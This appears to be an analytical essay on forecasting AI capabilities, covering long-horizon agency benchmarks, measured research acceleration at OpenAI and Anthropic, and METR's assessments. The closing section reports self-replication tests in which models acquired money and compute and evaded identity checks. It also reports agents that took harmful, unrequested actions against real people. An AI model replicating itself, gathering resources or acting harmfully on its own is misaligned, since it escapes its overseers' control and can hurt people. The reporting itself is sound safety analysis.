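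In a shop, most errors cost a little money and don't end the business, so the formula overstates the harm from ordinary mistakes. It can also overestimate recovery, because an agent has to notice an error before it can repair it. Srivastava and colleagues asked agents to write their own tests and use them to improve the software they were building. In 65% of cases, the software reached a near-perfect score on the agent's own tests, which typically contained only seven or eight examples. Opus 4.8's software improved by an average of 16.9 points on its own tests but only 3.2 on the hidden tests. An agent with such lenient checks will miss many of its mistakes.

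The formula also assumes that an error is equally likely at every step. This matters a great deal for forecasts about long projects. METR's logistic curve gives an agent with an eight-hour horizon about a 7% chance on a 167-hour task, a working month. If the agent instead had a constant chance of failing in each hour of the task, its chance of success would be 0.5^(167/8), or about one in two million. A third possibility is that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it has got through the early part of the job:

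p = 0.5^((t/h)^κ)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon, and κ is less than 1 if the risk falls over time. With κ at 0.7, the chance of success on the month-long task is about 0.3%. All three curves pass through 50% at eight hours and differ little on tasks near that length. METR has too few measurements on longer tasks to show which curve is right, so a one-day time horizon is very weak evidence of how an agent would do over a month.

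### Good averages and unreliable agents

Averages can hide the rare failures that matter most in long work. If one agent ends four vending runs with $8,750 and a fifth with nothing, and another ends all five with $7,000, both average $7,000. An owner with only one shop would much prefer the second agent. In the original test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 but lost money in one run.

A high success rate on single attempts can also hide unreliability. If its errors are independent, an agent that makes a simple judgement correctly 97% of the time has an 86% chance of doing so five times in a row (0.97⁵ = 0.86). If running a shop required 50 such judgements a week, the agent would get them all right in only 22% of weeks.

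*AppSci-Bench* tests consistency on longer work. Each agent builds the software three times, and its score on each test case is that of the worst version. Opus 5 reached 59.1%, while two weaker models scored zero because they couldn't reliably produce working software. A business could keep the best of several versions of a program, but it gets only one attempt at running a shop in a given year.

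### Which tests require long-horizon agency

A test requires long-horizon agency when the agent has to choose its own next task, earlier choices limit later ones, and the work lasts long enough for neglected problems to grow. Few tests meet all three conditions.

| Test | Who chooses the next task | How far a bad decision carries | Main abilities it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | The test's designers | To the end of one document or file | Professional knowledge |
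| Remote Labor Index | The client, in a fixed brief | To the end of one project | Range of skills, especially visual ones |
| OSWorld | The test's designers | To the end of one computer task | Operating software |
| ORGWorld | Partly the agent, within its responsibilities | To the end of one workday | Following rules as circumstances change |
| Vending-Bench 2 | The agent | Through a simulated year | Coherence and business sense |
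| Project Vend | The agent, with requests from customers | Through weeks of real trading | Coherence and handling people |
| AI Village | The agents, towards a given goal | Through days or weeks in public | Teamwork and coping with the open internet |

The AI Village is the least controlled of these. The nonprofit Sage has run it since 2025, giving models from several companies their own computers, a shared chat and a goal to pursue in public. In the first month, four agents worked for about two hours a day and raised roughly $2,000 for charity. They chose the charities and ran the campaign on the real internet, which no benchmark here requires. But there was no human team to compare them with, spectators could give them advice, and some people may have donated because the fundraisers were AIs. The goals and models have also changed repeatedly, so there is no single score to track over time.

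*AutoBuddy* (2026) tests the first condition more systematically. It generates a company with employees, messages, calendars and files, and leaves an always-on agent in one employee's workspace to find out what needs doing. The benchmark's software has a record of which tasks exist, so it can score whether the agent found them and whether it did them properly. The scores distinguish an agent that never noticed a problem from one that noticed it but couldn't solve it, which look alike from outside.

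The largest recent gains are on tests that require the least long-horizon agency. The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixfold in nine months, and GDPval scores rose from just under 50% to 74% in five months. People grade both tests, so the gains are evidence against Ruthenis's claim that progress will stall wherever a program can't do the grading. They are weaker evidence about whether AI systems can stay on track, which was central to the argument.

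Vending-Bench 2 is better evidence on that point, because its agents now remain coherent through thousands of messages. Simulations also weaken part of the case for expecting research first. A company can run ten thousand simulated shops and get each one's yearly profit within hours or days, which it could never do with real shops. But a simulated supplier can cheat only in ways that somebody programmed or another model invents, which limits what the agents can learn. In Anthropic's office, by contrast, staff found within a month that they could easily talk an AI shopkeeper into a discount.

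## AI's effect on research inside the companies

OpenAI and Anthropic use agents for their own research every day and have published figures on the results. The figures come from real work, with vague requests and code that other people wrote years ago, so they bear directly on whether AI is speeding up the research behind the next model. But the companies choose what to measure and publish, and many of their figures count activity, even though an agent can run a thousand experiments without improving a model.

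Labour uplift is how many times as much work researchers get done with AI as without it. Research acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they would without AI. A fivefold labour uplift may produce only a small research acceleration if researchers still have to wait for the same computers as before.

### Agents at work in OpenAI

OpenAI's research teams were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, described this as agents doing three days' work for every day a researcher works. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that the figure measures only how long agents run, in units of eight hours. A researcher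 who leaves three agents running for eight hours has used three agent-workdays, whether the agents fix a serious bug or pursue a hopeless idea. The figure could also understate the agents' contribution, since they usually work faster than people. OpenAI expects research to progress more slowly than its activity figures suggest, because the work has many other bottlenecks.

How often agents finish a task without help is more informative. In November OpenAI reported that agents finished 46% of researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, a person had to intervene in more than half of the successful ones. Agents therefore finished fewer than half of all tasks of that length alone, whatever their overall success rate.

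The trend in the completion rate is hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. If they learn what agents are good at and delegate more of it, the rate will rise even if the agents stay the same. If they give better agents harder work, the rate will understate the improvement. A benchmark avoids this problem by keeping its tasks fixed.

Results also vary widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex inference coding tasks. Inference code runs a trained model, and a program can test the code's speed and output, so the feedback argument implies that agents should do better at these tasks. They may fail because the code has to fit into a large existing system, where a change can cause problems that a quick test doesn't reveal. *ARE-bench*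 found a similar weakness when it tested whether agents respected a project's earlier decisions.

The heaviest users' agents cost up to $23,000 a day, which would be about $5.8 million for one researcher over 250 working days. OpenAI must expect a lot from agents to allow this, but a company in a race may spend heavily before it knows what it will get in return.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

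Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a METR study of the pace of progress at Anthropic, for which METR had much better access than outsiders usually get. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

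The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. If the first explanation is right, the company's true acceleration was smaller than 1.9.

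Part of the finding depends on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Adding Anthropic's latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Few people had expected that much, and according to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

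METR's staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they were confident the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models. They thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Research acceleration compares the present pace of research with what it would be without AI's help, whereas the 1.9 figure compares Anthropic's present pace with its past pace. If the past pace was 1 and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI contributes 0.72, and the pace without it would be 1.18. Research acceleration is then 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6. The same calculation for the all-developer figure of 1.4 gives about 1.3. Either effect would be substantial. Progress that would take eight months without AI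 would take five months at 1.6 and about six at 1.3.

Outsiders can't check how METR arrived at 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers to speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. It wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on the judgement of people who have seen the data and are still unsure. Most of them settled on a pace of about twice the historical rate, but would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

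The index also mainly measures progress on tasks with clear answers. If models' ability to run long, messy projects is improving at the old pace, or even more slowly, the index would hardly show it.

### What Anthropic told the public

Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious. *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (Benzinga, 2026) reported that the company's August risk report said AI had made its research significantly faster, but that the company did not believe it was moving twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. The public wording was accurate, but it would have been equally accurate if the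 estimate had been 1.2. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It disagreed about how close the company was to its own early warning threshold, and said those models might already have crossed it.

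METR had also criticised the previous report, from February, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of employees who used the model. METR (2026) found the sample too small and the questions too coarse and poorly framed, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also objected that the argument overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because its own tests and the model's public record showed that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough.

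### What developers believe about their own speed

METR distrusted the survey partly because of a randomised trial it had run in 2025. Experienced open-source programmers worked on real tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) records that the tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the programmers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

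The tools in that trial are long out of date. METR's *Progress Report December* (2026), which covers the winter up to February 2026, describes a follow-up in which newer models did speed programmers up. But this kind of trial no longer worked well, because some programmers refused to take part or withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The remaining tasks were the ones on which AI helped least, so the raw results probably underestimated the speedup.

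Many programmers had also started to run several agents at once. A programmer who works on three tasks in parallel and finishes them all after three hours has averaged one task per hour. A trial that times each task separately would record three hours for each and miss the gain.

The 2025 result is still a good reason to be careful with people's estimates of their own productivity. An earlier Anthropic system card, the document that accompanies a new model, gave a median self-reported uplift of 2x and a mean of more than 3x among heavy users, which suggests that a few people reported very large gains. A forum discussion started by the user wunan includes doubts about these figures, partly because of METR's trial. By late 2026, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12x. The programmers in the trial overestimated their speed by a factor of roughly 1.4, and correcting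 for an error of that size would reduce 12x to between 8x and 9x. But nobody knows whether people misjudge a large gain by the same factor as a small loss.

### Cotra's calculation

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates labour uplift without relying on what researchers believe. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The estimate starts from the premise that AI has roughly doubled the pace at which Anthropic's models improve. Cotra took this to mean that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its safety policy. Four days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, citing the progress it expected. Cotra then calculates in three steps how much faster researchers must be working to produce such an effect.

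**From capabilities to software.** A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the training methods use that power. Researchers improve only the methods. Suppose that better methods provided a share f of past progress, and that training compute keeps growing as before. To double the overall pace, methods have to improve faster by a factor of

1 + 1/f

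The factor is 3 if methods provided half of past progress and 2.5 if they provided two-thirds. Cotra considers this range of 2.5 to 3 reasonable, but widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

**From software to labour.** Better methods come from experiments, which need both researchers and computers. Cotra uses a standard economic formula, the Cobb–Douglas function, and gives the two inputs equal weight:

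rate of software progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute grows no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the increase in software progress. Doubling software progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

**Ideas get harder to find.** Each improvement leaves fewer easy ones, so a company needs more and more research effort to keep progressing at the same rate. The extra effort used to come from hiring and new computers. When progress speeds up, the company uses up easy ideas faster, but its human workforce still grows at about the old rate, so AI has to make up a larger difference every month. Cotra thinks that after several months of this, the necessary uplift has risen from between four and nine to perhaps ten, but calls the figure very uncertain.

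A tenfold uplift is a much larger gain than giving each researcher nine assistants, who would need instructions and get in one another's way. Cotra compares it to putting a researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside, so that they do everything, including thinking, ten times as fast. Anthropic probably couldn't have gained that much from hiring, no matter how many people it added.

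The staff's estimate of 12 is close to Cotra's 10, which is encouraging because the methods are so different. But the agreement isn't very strong evidence, since both figures are rough, and modest changes to Cotra's assumptions change the result a lot. The table shows the labour uplift after the second step, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

| Assumptions | Labour uplift needed |
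|---|---|
| Cotra's: software progress 2 to 3 times as fast, equal weights, experiment compute on its old trend | 4 to 9 |
| Same, but labour has a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45 | 3.5 to 7.4 |
| Same as Cotra's, but labour and compute replace each other poorly (σ = 0.7) | 5 to 26 |
| Same as Cotra's, but experiment compute grows as much as labour | 2 to 3 |
| Overall progress only 1.4 times as fast, other assumptions as in Cotra's first two steps | 2.6 to 3.2 |

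Here σ is again the elasticity of substitution. When computers are a serious bottleneck, a measured doubling in the pace of progress implies that researchers have become enormously more productive. The factors in the last two rows lower the implied uplift, and there is some evidence for both.

### Work other than coding

A researcher at METR asked how much labour uplift faster coding alone could produce. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. That doesn't make them eight times as productive, because they also have to think, read, plan experiments, interpret results and talk to one another.

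With the Cobb–Douglas formula and equal weights, eight times as much code multiplies a researcher's total output by √8, or about 2.8. This assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time, that AI doesn't help with the other half, and that the new code is as useful as the old.

The result hardly depends on how well code can replace other work. Let s be the speed-up in coding, U the labour uplift and M the increase in code, and let σ now measure how easily coding and other research work replace each other. If researchers divide their time as productively as possible, then

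U = (½ s^(σ−1) + ½)^(1/(σ−1)) and M = s^σ × U^(1−σ)

Setting M to 8 gives these results:

| σ | Coding speed-up | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend the time they save on other tasks, so they produce eight times as much code only when coding has become extremely fast. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of the day coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough. The uplift is similar in both cases. Anthropic could narrow the range of possible speed-ups by publishing how its researchers divide their time.

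The quality of the code makes more difference. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If AI-written code is 1.8 times as wordy, the real increase at Anthropic was about 4.4-fold, and the uplift falls to 2.1. People also use agents to write things they would not have written themselves, such as extra charts or small internal tools. A colleague suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that half of it might have very little value. The real increase would then be about 2.7-fold, and the uplift about 1.6. The METR researcher allowed for some of this in a central estimate of about 2.5.

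One programmer who replied to the analysis said that agents let their team test more product ideas, but that producing more code didn't make good ideas come up more often. The agents in the shadow evaluations had similar trouble with research.

An uplift of 2.5 is far below Cotra's ten. Part of the gap may be because the lower figure describes the spring, and Anthropic had stronger models by October. If AI helped only with code, the same formula would require a hundredfold increase in useful code for a labour uplift of ten. If useful code rose eightfold, researchers would have to do everything else more than 12 times as fast to reach the same uplift. For Cotra's figure to be right, AI must already save researchers a great deal of time on reading, analysis and planning, or code output must have grown enormously since the spring. If neither is true, Anthropic's progress had some other cause.

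### More computers for experiments

Computing power is the leading candidate for a cause of the acceleration other than AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also use computing power to test ideas that never go into a released model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for experiments, because researchers would otherwise produce ideas faster than they could test them. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for this computing power reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half.

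Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute stays on its old trend, labour has to increase by a factor of 3.5 to double the rate of progress. If both inputs rise together, each only has to double. Doubling labour alone would multiply the rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so it would produce 46% of the gain from doubling both.

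But AI's share depends on the order in which the two causes are counted. Extra compute alone would have raised the rate to 2^0.45, or 1.37, times its original level. Adding AI raises the rate to 2 times that level, so AI would account for 63% of the gain. Either order is valid, because each input makes the other more valuable. Anthropic may also have bought the extra computers because AI had made its researchers faster, in which case AI indirectly caused that part of the gain too.

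The dispute matters more for labour uplift than for research acceleration. If experiment compute has grown along with labour, a twofold or threefold uplift could produce the pace METR measured, without the extra uplift Cotra adds for harder ideas. That is close to the estimate based on coding. In that case, the speed-up would also be easier to slow, because Anthropic can increase compute only as fast as it can buy chips and build data centres. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how METR weighed the limits on compute.

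### People still choose the direction

None of these estimates requires AI to decide what a company should study. OpenAI wrote in September that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In its November figures, agents did little high-level planning. Anthropic wrote in April that AI had helped mostly with carrying out engineering work and less with research judgement.

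The division of work is changing quickly, however. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, compared with less than 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, so "led" is closer to running a project for a manager than to choosing the company's research programme. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had led, and they may have overestimated it. But a consistent bias would affect both months, so it is unlikely to explain such a large rise.

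Partial automation of AI research has therefore arrived before competent long-horizon agency, at least in the companies that have published data. It has probably noticeably sped up progress on well-specified tasks, while agents at OpenAI often need help with tasks that take less than a day. Paleka expected this when he argued that AI could accelerate research without being able to do it alone. These results are weaker evidence that full automation will come first, because people still supply the judgement that long projects outside research also need.

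A sustained speed-up would also shorten the lag between the two milestones. If competent long-horizon agency needed four more years of research at the old pace, it would need two at double that pace. But METR measured the doubling on tasks with clear answers, and progress on long, open-ended work may not have sped up nearly as much.

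## Comparing the two trends on one scale

The lag between the milestones depends on how far apart AI's abilities in the two areas are now and how fast each is growing. Time horizons measure ability in hours of human work, so in principle they could be used to calculate the lag. But METR measures them mainly on software, and there is no comparable series for running a shop or other work that lasts months. The closest substitute with enough data is operating a computer, which an agent would have to do in almost any office job.

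### From a gap in horizons to a lag in months

Suppose one horizon is R times as long as another, and the shorter one doubles every D months. It has to double log₂(R) times to reach the longer one's present level, so

lag = D × log₂(R)

An eightfold gap is three doublings, or a year if each takes four months. A 64-fold gap takes only twice as long to close.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) provides values for R and D. METR estimated how long people take to complete the tasks in nine existing benchmarks, ranging from mathematics contests to self-driving, and fitted its logistic curve to published scores for most of the benchmarks. In coding, mathematics and science, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate.

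With round figures of an hour for coding, two minutes for computer use and four months per doubling, R is 30 and the lag is 4 × log₂(30), or about 20 months. Computer use would then reach coding's July 2025 level in March 2027. METR's range for the gap gives a lag of 21 to 27 months, which fits its description of computer use as about two years behind.

By December 2026, 17 months into that period, the computer-use horizon should be about 38 minutes. Assuming METR's usual slope, GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 implies a horizon about three times as long as a person needs for a typical task, so the forecast is on track if people need about 12 minutes. Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, which suggests the new tasks are much longer than the two-minute ones in the original test, though agents can be slow at things people do quickly. March 2027 looks plausible, but these scores aren't enough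 to confirm it.

Errors in the human completion times carry over to the lag. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which covers unusual machine-learning problems, uses language models' estimates of how long people would need. The benchmark developer's own estimates for three of the tasks were three to eight times shorter. An error of that size in one domain but not the other would change a 20-month lag by 6 to 12 months.

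The gap may also have little to do with agency. OSWorld reports inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures it sampled. Clicking can't be the whole explanation, because METR found a similar gap on WebArena, where agents can read a web page's structure as text. But neither test shows whether an agent can keep to a plan for weeks.

### When the trends grow at different rates

If both horizons double every four months, the gap stays at a factor of 30 and the lag stays at 20 months. If coding doubles every D₁ months and computer use every D₂, the lag after t months is

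D₂ × log₂(R) + t × (D₂/D₁ − 1)

The table starts from a 30-fold gap in each case.

| Coding doubles every | Computer use doubles every | Lag at the start | Gap after 20 months | Lag after 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 20 months | 30-fold | 20 months |
| 3 months | 4 months | 20 months | 95-fold | 26 months |
| 4 months | 3 months | 15 months | 9-fold | 10 months |
| 4 months | 20 months | 98 months | 480-fold | 178 months |

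At METR's latest doubling time for software, about three months, the gap would widen unless computer use has also sped up. Even if computer use doubled every three months and software every four, computer use would take almost five years to catch up.

The 20-month doubling time comes from Tesla's driver-assistance software. METR counted an hour of driving without the driver taking over as success on an hour-long task. If drivers take over every k minutes on average, and are equally likely to at any moment, the chance of driving for t minutes without a takeover is e^(−t/k). The 50% horizon is k × ln 2, or 42 minutes if takeovers happen once an hour. Drivers may use the software only on roads they know it can handle, and METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla. The Tesla series is the only one from everyday use, and it grew the slowest. METR had too little data on domains with short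 horizons to tell whether they usually catch up or stagnate.

A lag between horizons is also different from a lag between milestones, which may require horizons of different lengths. If automated research needs a horizon of H₁, the other ability needs H₂, and both trends double every D months, then the other ability arrives later by

D × log₂(R × H₂/H₁)

months. A negative result means that it arrives first. Suppose automating research takes a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours. With R at 30, any ability outside research that needs a horizon of less than about five and a half hours would come earlier, even though its trend is far behind. If an agent could do serious damage with half a day of ordinary office work, it could be dangerous before research was automated. Running a shop for six months would come much later.

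### Human time as a measure of difficulty

These calculations assume that longer tasks are harder and that each doubling is about equally hard. Drew Nguyen and Fithian examined both assumptions using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. In METR's model, the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve, f, which could be steep in some places and flat in others:

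ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α is a model's ability, and f(log₂ t) is the typical difficulty of a task that takes people t minutes. The fitted curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and rises in a roughly straight line elsewhere, so raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 to 300. For tasks left out of the fitting, the curve predicted success better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes.

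Computer use stood at about two minutes in 2025. If computer-use tasks have the same flat stretch, which is only a guess, agents could go from two minutes to 30 with little improvement in underlying ability. In the extreme case, that step would take no time, leaving only the doubling from 30 minutes to an hour, and the lag would be four months instead of 20. The curve could turn flat or steep again beyond the longest tasks in METR's set, and work that lasts for months is entirely in that unmeasured range.

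Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into time. After rescaling, the results were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on software tasks even where the hours are misleading.

For some kinds of work, length hardly predicts difficulty. Models answered questions about hour-long videos almost as well as questions about short ones, and extending that trend would give a meaningless horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. METR excludes such benchmarks from its main comparison. The Remote Labor Index covers far more of the work outside research than OSWorld does, but it has the same problem, so it gives no horizon to put into the formula.

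### Benchmarks and everyday research

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons based on benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Naam compared them with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. At an 80% success rate, a model's benchmark horizon was 33 times the one seen inside OpenAI and 41 times the one seen inside Google. For the best models available on 1 September, the benchmark horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply real-work horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

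Naam records three replies. One is that the Epoch Capabilities Index, from which Naam calculated the benchmark horizons, may not be the best measure. Naam's estimate does look high. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the 80% horizon of the best public models in early 2026 at a bit over an hour. If that horizon had grown at METR's latest rate from Claude Opus 4.6's release in February, it would have reached about six hours by September, less than a quarter of Naam's estimate. But the starting point is very uncertain, since Planned Obsolescence gives a twelvefold range for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon.

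Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of its competitors. This could explain part of the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare work at OpenAI and Google with the best model from any company. It doesn't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which use the same model on both sides.

Finally, some real tasks are impossible, for instance because the data someone asks for don't exist. If 10% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach an 80% threshold overall. If 20% are impossible, it has to succeed on all the others. With METR's usual slope, 10% impossible tasks would cut an agent's measured horizon by more than half, 15% would cut it to a fifth, and 19% would cut it to about a thirtieth, which would account for nearly all of the gap at OpenAI.

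Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, calculates that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. If Moss is right, the gap at OpenAI shrinks from a factor of 33 to about three. METR also times newcomers, who can be many times slower than experienced staff. If OpenAI measures tasks by how long its own researchers would need, that difference could account for the remaining gap. These explanations overlap, so multiplying their effects would be wrong.

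OpenAI's other figures fit this reading. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, so their 50% horizon is probably around two hours. If both figures count success in the same way, that is roughly ten times their 80% horizon. The ratio was similar for Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks, but only four to six for earlier models. A high ratio means that success falls slowly as tasks get longer, which would be expected if tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty or some of them are impossible. A researcher who needs agents to be right 80% of the time can still hand over only short jobs.

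Naam's ratios compare benchmarks with practice within AI research, not research with other kinds of agency, so they can't replace R in the lag formula. If real office work is also 33 times harder than its benchmarks, the two discounts cancel and R stays at 30. If the discount outside research is ten times larger, R becomes 300, which adds about 13 months to the lag. A smaller discount would shorten the lag. METR expects real tasks to be harder than benchmark tasks in every domain, but doesn't know by how much, or whether AI performance on them also improves more slowly.

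### What "reliably precedes" would require

One capability reliably precedes another if the order is the same in many models, from different developers, and at every success rate that matters. Coding's lead over computer use in 2025 largely meets this standard. METR's trend lines follow the best model on each benchmark, which may not be the same model, but the leading models had similar software horizons. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, and 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3. These differences are tiny compared with the 30-fold gap between coding and computer use, so it is very unlikely that any of these models was better at computer use than at coding.

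The order also holds at an 80% success rate. METR (2026) gives the horizon at any success rate p as

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon. If β is the same in both domains, R is the same at every threshold. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld and had to assume that β was the same as for software. But even if computer-use performance fell so sharply with length that the 80% and 50% horizons were equal, R would drop only from 30 to about six. At 99% the order could reverse, because coding's horizon would be about 200 times shorter than at 50%. Nearly perfect reliability matters a great deal to someone who wants to leave an agent alone with a business, so the exception is relevant.

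On the research side, *WeirdML Time Horizons* gives some independent support for rapid growth. Horizons doubled every 4.8 months across ten successive record-holding models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But they were shorter when the benchmark demanded higher scores, even on tasks estimated to take humans the same time. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which fitted METR's curve to mathematical programming puzzles, likewise treats each horizon as a summary of one benchmark, which depends on the choice of tasks and human baseline.

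Even if dozens of models showed the same order, they would still not be dozens of independent observations. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, which is why Epoch AI can combine them into one index. If a single general ability drives both coding and computer use, a fixed difference in difficulty between the two will produce the same order in every model. That order would last as long as the ability drove both, and the lag would depend on how fast the ability grew.

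Assuming that models have a single underlying ability can also hide the gap. *BRIDGE* (2026) puts benchmarks as different as SWE-bench and GDPval on one scale by estimating human completion times from how hard models find the tasks, with METR's tasks as the reference. If models find office work unusually hard for its length, this method will overestimate how long the work takes people and so hide the models' weakness at it.

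Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people who expect slower progress usually reject the idea that one ability will take AI from research to everything else. They think AI will gain other skills only once it has data from outside AI research. METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic does not address this disagreement, because it concerns only AI research. If the people who expect slower progress are right, the two trends could diverge just when research becomes highly automated, and past lags would be a poor guide to future ones.

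The choice of benchmarks also biases the comparison. Researchers prefer tasks that are cheap to run and easy to score, and METR suspects that they also tend to choose domains where progress is about to happen. Slow domains are therefore underrepresented. OSWorld is also easy to score, so the comparison covers only easily scored parts of research and of other work. Within research, models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's account of METR's November update. *My picture of the present in AI* says that time horizons in software increasingly depend on which tasks are in the test.

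The data therefore show that coding came before computer use, but not that automated research will come before long-horizon agency. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. If the spread is a thousandfold and horizons double every four months, the slowest kind of work would trail the fastest by 40 months. Research may require some of the skills AI is slowest to learn, and a company can't fully automate its research until AI has learned them all.

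## Replication tests and incidents of unintended autonomous action

A company can't fully automate its research until AI has learned all the skills involved, but a few of the skills AI learns earlier may be enough to make an agent dangerous. Researchers have tested part of this by measuring whether models can copy themselves to other computers and stay there. In 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took harmful actions against real people and organisations without being asked to.

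### Copying and persisting

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives results for 11 of RepliBench's 20 tests, drawn from all four stages of replication. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at getting money and computing power, for example by passing a financial service's identity checks or buying time from a cloud provider. They still struggled to install a copy on the new computers and to keep access to those computers.

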